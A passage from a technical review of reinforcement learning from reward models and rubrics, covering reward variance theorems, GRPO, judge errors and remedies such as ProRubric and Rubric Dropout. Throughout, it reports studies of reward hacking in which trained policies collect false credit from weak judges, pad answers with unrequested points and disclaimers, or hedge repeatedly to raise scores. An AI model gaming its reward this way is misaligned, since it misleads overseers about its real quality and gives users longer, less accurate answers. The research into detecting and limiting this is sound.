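At the start of training, this is 0.0010 for the reward model with perfect order and 0.028 for the one with the swap. The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 27 times as fast.

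The position of the swap doesn't affect this initial rate, but it does affect which answer the policy ends up giving. If the reward model swaps the two worst answers, the policy still ends up giving the best one. If it swaps the two best, the policy settles on an answer with a quality of 2/3, and the policy trained with the slower reward model eventually overtakes it.

### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues prove three general results of this kind. For all three, they assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient, rather than an estimate from sampled answers, in infinitely small steps. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average true reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$.

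Their result on speed covers any language model that generates text token by token in the usual way:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

The average is over the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. If $C$ stays the same, a variance a thousand times lower makes the minimum time ten times longer. Low variance slows training because it makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly afterwards. The inequality gives only a minimum time, so training can also be slow when the variance is high. In principle, the network's outputs could become more sensitive to its weights during training, which would weaken the limit.

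The result on accuracy uses a simpler policy with a separate logit for every prompt and answer, as in the example. For any starting policy and any time $T$, there are two reward models, $r$ and $r'$, such that

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; t_\gamma \ge T, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(r') \le \frac{2}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \;\text{ and }\; t_\gamma = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^\gamma\mid x)}\right)$$

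Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers and $y^\gamma$ is one good enough to provide the required improvement. The perfectly accurate $r$ ranks all the answers correctly but separates their scores by tiny amounts. $r'$ scores $y^\gamma$ at 1 and gives the rest low scores in the wrong order. With a thousand possible answers, the accuracy of $r'$ is at most 0.2%. It trains the policy quickly only if the policy already produces $y^\gamma$ reasonably often and the KL penalty is small.

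A more general version of this theorem holds for nearly any two accuracies, so at almost every level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that accuracy slows training. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models aren't inherently poor for training and are usually less prone to overoptimisation. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters.

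The remaining theorem shows that which reward model trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. It uses the same simple kind of policy and constructs two reward models and two groups of starting policies with the same average true reward. For policies in one group, $t_\gamma$ is bounded by a constant with the first reward model but can be arbitrarily long with the second. For policies in the other group, the reverse holds. Each reward model gives a high score to a single good answer and the minimum to everything else, so it provides almost no signal to a policy that hardly ever gives that answer. Similarly, a reward for exact dates can improve a policy that sometimes gives them, but does little for one that never does. Low reward variance might contribute to the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' experiments, though the theorem does not address lineage.

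### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the reference reward and relabelled all the preference pairs with it. They then trained five reward models, which differed in how many of their training pairs were on-policy. The other pairs were off-policy, taken from UltraFeedback's own answers, which other models had written.

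A sixth reward model uses the reference reward but multiplies the scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This leaves the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, so accuracy remains 100%, but the policy has almost nothing to learn from on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
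| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed reference reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The variances are comparable because the team divided each reward model's scores by their overall standard deviation, calculated from ten answers to each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share of the variation between answers to the same prompt. This share is 63% for the reward model trained only on on-policy pairs. The other 37% comes from differences between prompts, which don't help a policy choose between two answers to the same prompt.

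The team trained the policy three times with each reward model, using a form of reinforcement learning called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). The policy writes several answers to each prompt, here two, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. After one epoch, the gain in reference reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The best predictor was an average of reward variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

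In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the reference reward faster than training on the reference reward itself. With longer training, however, the reference reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall. Policies trained on the accurate reward models also reached a given reference reward with less KL divergence. An epoch here covers only half of the prompts, so the correlations describe a very early stage of training.

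The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the compressed reward model, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with very low reward variance. It is a fair test of the theorem, but a developer is unlikely to come across a reward model that works normally on half of the prompts and barely at all on the rest. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by on-policy accuracy and by reward variance, so the results for those five don't establish which of the two mattered. Off-policy accuracy ranks them differently. The reward model that was least accurate on UltraFeedback's answers, at 63.0%, was the most accurate on the policy's own answers.

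A correlation from so few reward models is also very uncertain. If there were six, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The team repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The table shows each measure's correlation with the gain in reference reward after one epoch.

| Policy and set-up | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
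|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another reference reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Reward variance alone is a much weaker predictor of the gain in reference reward for the smaller policy. It still predicts the gain in proxy reward well, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.94, but much of that gain doesn't carry over to the reference reward. The average of variance and accuracy is a good predictor in every version but one. In that version, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, which the team thinks explains the weak result.

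### Four published reward models

In a second set of experiments, closer to the choice a developer faces, Razin and colleagues used each of four published reward models to train six starting policies. For each policy, the table compares the largest gain in reference reward with the gain from the reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy and the gain from the one with the highest reward variance.

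| Starting policy | Largest gain | Highest on-policy accuracy | Highest reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | 0.320 | 0.320 or 0.278 (tie) | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned by the team | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

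RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies. It produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy but never the largest gain in reference reward. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers, at 64% to 68%. On-policy accuracy is a better guide than variance for choosing among these reward models, although using it would have given up about a fifth of the possible gain for Pythia-2.8B.

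Each of three reward models came first for at least one of the six policies, as the theorem about matching would suggest, but the one with the highest RewardBench score came first for four. Some of the differences are also small. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four gains lie between 0.091 and 0.099, a spread within the variation between runs.

### Normalisation and GRPO

If low variance slows training, an obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by some number $c$ above 1. This raises the variance by a factor of $c^2$. With a KL penalty, it has the same effect on the objective as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, because

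$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the scores didn't change the trends. They note that when the variance is low, noise can dominate a gradient estimated from a few answers, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the signal. Their optimiser, Adam, is another likely reason, because it adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradient and so cancels much of any change in scale.

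The last row of the Pythia table comes from a stricter test, in which the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. This gives every reward model the same average variance during training, so the theorem about speed predicts no difference between them. Yet the variances from the original scale still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward. The team takes this as evidence that the relationship doesn't depend on the normalisation. It also means that average variance can't be the whole mechanism. The distribution of variance over prompts may matter too, since the compressed reward model still has almost no variance on half of the prompts.

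Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) standardises the rewards within each prompt's group of answers. For the four answers in the earlier example, the perfectly accurate reward model's scores, which run from 0.50 to 0.53, become advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. The less accurate model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, become the same four numbers with two of them swapped. The small gaps between the accurate model's scores are no longer a disadvantage, and it now improves the policy 1.25 times as fast as the other model. On this simple analysis, the paradox should largely disappear under GRPO, unless the scores are exactly tied or the policy keeps writing the same answer.

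Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of the four published reward models with GRPO, using three of the starting policies. They did not use GRPO with the compressed reward model, which would have been the most direct test. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was clearly best for Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.131 against at most 0.101 for the others. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, all four gains fell between 0.274 and 0.290, within the variation between runs. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the top two were also too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B again had the highest variance and the largest gain in proxy reward, but not the largest gain in reference reward. These runs suggest that the best reward model can still depend on the policy under GRPO, but they don't show whether a perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps would still be slow.

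### Errors that speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that even a reward model with large gaps can sometimes train a policy faster by scoring an answer incorrectly. Suppose a policy answers the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 with both names 1% of the time and with only "Arthur Meighen" 30% of the time. The other 69% of its answers are wrong in many different ways. The true rewards are 1 for the complete answer, 0.8 for the incomplete one and −1 for a wrong one, so the policy's average true reward is −0.44.

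Each logit changes at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$, so the incomplete answer's logit rises at 0.372 and the complete answer's at 0.0144. The incomplete answer's logit rises so much faster that the complete answer becomes less likely at first. The policy can then stall, because the gradient almost vanishes once the policy gives the same answer nearly every time. If the reward model mistakenly scores the incomplete answer −1, the average reward is −0.98 and only the complete answer scores above it, so the complete answer becomes more likely from the start.

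The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that making one answer more likely doesn't directly raise the logit of another. In a real network, making one answer more likely tends to make similar answers more likely too, and the paper shows that a mediocre answer then doesn't necessarily block a better one. "Arthur Meighen" is part of the complete answer, so the effect could be much weaker than the example suggests.

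The paper also identifies errors that make little difference. If the reward model gives an answer too low a score, and the score is below the policy's average reward, training usually makes the answer less likely whatever the exact score. Unless it was the best answer available, little is lost. *Harm-aware accuracy* therefore ignores some misranked pairs. It counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y_l) < \max\big\{r(x,y_w),\; \bar V(x)\big\}$$

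where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one and $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. Suppose this average is 0.5. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the other 0.3, ordinary accuracy counts an error and harm-aware accuracy doesn't.

The team trained four policies with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in reference reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 even on the policies' own training prompts, and correlations were sometimes negative. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to write the answers didn't consistently help.

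Another experiment tested the effect of partial credit. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so developers can't rely on either one in general.

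### Where the variance comes from

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, object that high variance is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality. If $u$ is an answer's true quality, the variance of its score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid u]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid u)\big]$$

The first term of the sum is the variance between better and worse answers, which helps the policy improve. The second is the variance between equally good answers, which rewards the policy for something other than quality.

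In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so either name is correct. A Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 but Farah −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year. On questions like this from RewardBench 2, four popular reward models scored a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one in 93% to 99% of pairs. But they gave two equally good answers nearly the same score in only 35% to 45% of pairs. Benchmarks that always pair a better answer with a worse one can't reveal this problem.

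GRPO can make this problem worse by amplifying small differences in score. If a policy writes eight equally good answers and their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages as large as if the scores had differed widely. This helps when the small differences reflect real quality, as in the example with four answers, but if they come from a bias toward famous names, the policy learns to give famous names.

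To prevent this, Viswanathan and colleagues score each answer several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group answers whose scores probably don't differ meaningfully and give every answer in a group the same whole-number reward, which deliberately removes some of the variance.

They tested the method on reward models with a known fault. In the training data, 80% of the pairs favoured following the instructions correctly and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy trained on the raw scores got better at the task, then worse as it hedged increasingly often. By step 112, it was answering a riddle with sentences that repeated "possibly" many times. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its progress on the task.

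The paper compared grouped and raw scores in 24 settings, covering every combination of four published reward models, three tests and two KL penalties. Grouping clearly helped in ten, and the paper counts no significant losses. One average did fall from 51.6 to 33.4 on the MATH test, but the paper doesn't count this as a loss because the three runs varied so much. In one of them, the model had failed completely, answering the example questions in the prompt instead of the real one.

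Several of the gains come from limiting the damage that training does to the policy. With a reward model called GRM and a weak KL penalty, training lowered the policy's MATH score from 47.2 to 39.5 without grouping and to 45.9 with it.

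## Whether written rubrics close the gap

A rubric states the standard for a good answer instead of leaving a reward model to infer it from preference labels. A developer can list what an answer should contain, what it should avoid and how much each point matters, and can later see which criteria an answer met. The judge can still misapply a criterion, or the rubric can omit something important.

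### From criteria to a reward

Each prompt has its own criteria, and criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. A judge reads the answer and gives each criterion a verdict $c_k$ of 1 for yes or 0 for no. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A model asked who was Canada's prime minister in 1920 could give a short answer, "Borden until July 1920, then Meighen", or a longer one, "Borden until July 1920, when he retired in poor health, then Meighen, who governed until 1926". The 1926 date in the longer answer is wrong.

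| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Robert Borden | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Names Arthur Meighen | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Dates the change to July 1920 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Explains why Borden left | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Contains no false dates | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.92 | 0.77 |

If the judge overlooked the false date, the long answer would score 1.00 and beat the short one. It would also score 1.00 if the rubric lacked the last criterion. A better judge would notice the false date but couldn't supply a missing criterion.

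The weights in the example come from *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up scores for individual criteria.

### The first results

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using reference answers as a guide. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a policy whose judge rated answers without a rubric or reference answer, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (Both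 figures are relative improvements.)

A further experiment, with training and test prompts both from HealthBench, separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
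| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric adds about eight points when there is no reference answer and about four when there is one. The rubric-trained policies in this table all used the single rating instead of the weighted sum, which did slightly worse overall in the main experiments. Using one generic list of criteria for every prompt also did worse than using criteria written for each prompt. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics too, so it may miss the same problems the training rubrics miss. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this limitation, but the gain there was much smaller.

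*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison because the same judge scored answers with and without a checklist, and those scores determined the preference pairs for DPO. On InFoBench, a test of instructions with several requirements, the untrained policy scored 78.1. Training without the checklist lowered this to 76.1, and training with it raised it to 84.1. Two published reward models also raised the InFoBench score, but they lowered the average on IFEval, where a program can check each requirement, from 77.3 to 76.0. Training with the checklist raised that average to 78.6. However, one of those reward models did far better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, so the results don't fully support the paper's title.

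In the same project's initial experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, contain no off-topic material, and use a suitable tone.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two kinds of failure separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. For each subject, they ran training twice with otherwise identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training. The panel's unanimous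 verdicts provided the reference reward, so any gap between it and the training judge's reward comes from the judges, not the criteria.

On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

To see what happens during training, the team measured the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected:

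$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over the criteria for all test prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
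|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the weak judge's new credits were for criteria that all three panel members thought the answer failed. This share rose similarly for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It seems to have risen both because the policy collected more false credits and because real improvements became rarer. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

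HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge still produced a policy that scored well above the untrained one, but stopping earlier would have produced a better policy.

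The strong judge's exploitation rate is harder to interpret, because the panel may not be more accurate than the strong judge. The team compared each judge's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The strong judge could therefore well be right when it credits a criterion that the panel rejects.

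### Three ways judges err

The team had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples below illustrate each group using the Canadian question.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires both names, and the answer gives only Meighen. |
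| Inferring something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a statement that Borden retired, and the answer says only that Meighen took over. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires the date Meighen took office, and the answer gives the date of an election. |

In all three types of error, the judge gives credit for information that the answer doesn't contain, which makes the policy's answers look more complete than they are. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors occur because checking answers against rubrics is difficult, not because of one model's weaknesses. A developer could make some of them less likely by splitting a criterion that requires two names into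 two criteria.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is impractical for many developers. As an alternative, the team proposes the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric $C$ in its instructions. The method then measures how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

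$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ gives an average per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had been given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap followed the reference reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward was still near its peak when the run ended, so it gave no reason to stop.

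With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained medical policy earned a reference reward of 0.75, about twice what any checkpoint of the weak-judge run earned without it. Training therefore mostly has to teach the policy which points to cover, rather than new medical knowledge. But the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it is measured against answers written with the rubric.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

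Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a strong judge is enough. The three panel models compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the untrained policy on 500 prompts, once using the rubrics and once without them. On the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a majority winner, the judges with rubrics preferred the trained policy 373 times (86%), while the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained policy 355 times (82%). (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't match these counts.)

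Without the rubrics, the judges also rated each quality from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

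Only completeness clearly improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three judge models scored the answers higher on completeness and lower on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge.

The lower factuality ratings may depend partly on the judges' instructions. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The factuality scale also uses the number of false claims rather than their share, so one or two mean a 5 and three or four mean a 3. An answer nearly three times as long can therefore get a lower rating even if each claim is as reliable as before. When the team extracted claims from the answers, answers that covered more of the listed points tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but coverage was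 almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (−0.01). A patient would still read more false statements, though the policy may not have become less reliable per claim.

### Why the rubrics reward long answers

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric that illustrates the problem. The question is about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. Two of the 16 criteria call for a brief answer that stays on the age range. Others require a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the condition, each used at least twice. A policy can satisfy far more of the criteria with a long answer than with a brief one that gives only the age range.

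Mahmoud and colleagues found the same imbalance across 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

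Suppose a rubric has 25 criteria, each worth 4% of the reward, and only one of them forbids false statements. If a policy adds a sentence that has a 30% chance of meeting a new criterion and a 20% chance of being false, it gains 1.2 percentage points on average and loses at most 0.8, so the sentence raises the expected reward. Once the answer contains one false statement, further errors don't reduce the reward. Digressions don't reduce it either if no criterion covers relevance. Ryu and colleagues corrected this imbalance between recall and precision by adding a precision term.

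The explanation fits the data well, but the team didn't test it by changing the balance of criteria and training again. They link the weaker effects on HealthBench prompts to that benchmark's more balanced rubrics, where 76.1% of the weight rewards inclusion. That balance can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings given without rubrics, since neither the policy nor those judges had seen the HealthBench criteria. A more likely reason is that answers to the HealthBench prompts grew less, by a factor of 1.7.

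### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the one decision that matters make up the points with advice nobody asked for. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

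They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored the results in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and made answers about four times as long. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria.

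The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_g \tilde w_g \prod_{i\in g} q_i}{\sum_g \tilde w_g}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, and $\tilde w_g$ is the total weight of group $g$. If a group has three equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets two of them gets two thirds of the group's weight under a sum and nothing under this rule. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*. This clause names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

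| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
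| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost and also improved coverage. But a single overall rating of the unchanged checklist did just as well, and Gunjal and colleagues had already found in 2025 that such a rating worked slightly better than summing the scores for each criterion. In medicine, not rewarding each criterion separately seems to matter more than how the criteria are grouped. In science, however, the overall rating and simple grouping recovered at most 3.2 points, against 7.5 for ProRubric.

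ProRubric's answers are still less appropriate than the untrained policy's, because the reward adds up the groups' scores, so an answer can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Adding a mild KL penalty to ProRubric brought appropriateness much closer to the untrained policy's level and kept some of the gain in coverage.

The loss varies by subject and by judge. On a version of the measure that suits all four subjects, appropriateness with the weighted sum fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. The medical figures in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose ratings agree with physicians' ratings slightly less well than physicians' ratings agree with each other. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the order was the same but the differences were much smaller. Appropriateness fell from 78.0 to 69.8, and ProRubric scored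 75.9.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum, but at each training step their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward, leaving at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

The aim is to make narrow tricks unreliable. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ is above the group's average. If training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the group, $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$, shrinks on average by the factor $1-f$, which GRPO's standardisation cancels. The random part of the lead has variance

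$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

When $f$ is one half, an answer's lead of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it comes from a single criterion and 0.16 if it is spread evenly over ten. Spreading the lead therefore gives training a steadier signal. The team offers this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism.

The policies were Qwen3 models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference score. The medical test was the hard portion of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, which contains questions about research fields. The late score below is the 8-billion-parameter policy's average over steps 400 to 600.

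| Test and reward | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the late score by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but the best score by only 0.3 and 2.3. A developer who could find the best checkpoint would therefore gain more by stopping there, with or without dropout. Dropout is useful when finding that checkpoint is too expensive, since it needs no extra calls to a judge. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what matters.

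Most settings have only one training run, and scores can vary between runs. The 4-billion-parameter medical policy scored 26.2% with half the criteria dropped, but only 23.1% when that run was repeated, compared with 23.2% with the full rubric. The medical effect may be mostly noise, but the science effect at 8 billion parameters is large enough to be more convincing.

Some rubrics contain near-duplicates, which weakens the method. If three criteria require the same thing and training drops each with probability 1/2, all three disappear together only one time in eight. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. This raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, however, the gain depends on which repeated runs one compares.

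### What better judges and better criteria can repair

A stronger judge gives fewer false credits, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments it also reduced the damage to overall quality. When GPT-5.4 rated answers without rubrics, the stronger judge shrank the fall in quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best case, which was science with the stronger judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one. Price also limits the use of stronger judges. Yang and colleagues could afford their reference judge only for occasional checks because it cost 20 times as much as their training judge.

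In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study judge errors under controlled conditions by giving a judge known biases. Researchers then know which fault a policy might exploit and can identify when it starts to do so. This lets them test warning systems, but only against biases that somebody has thought of.

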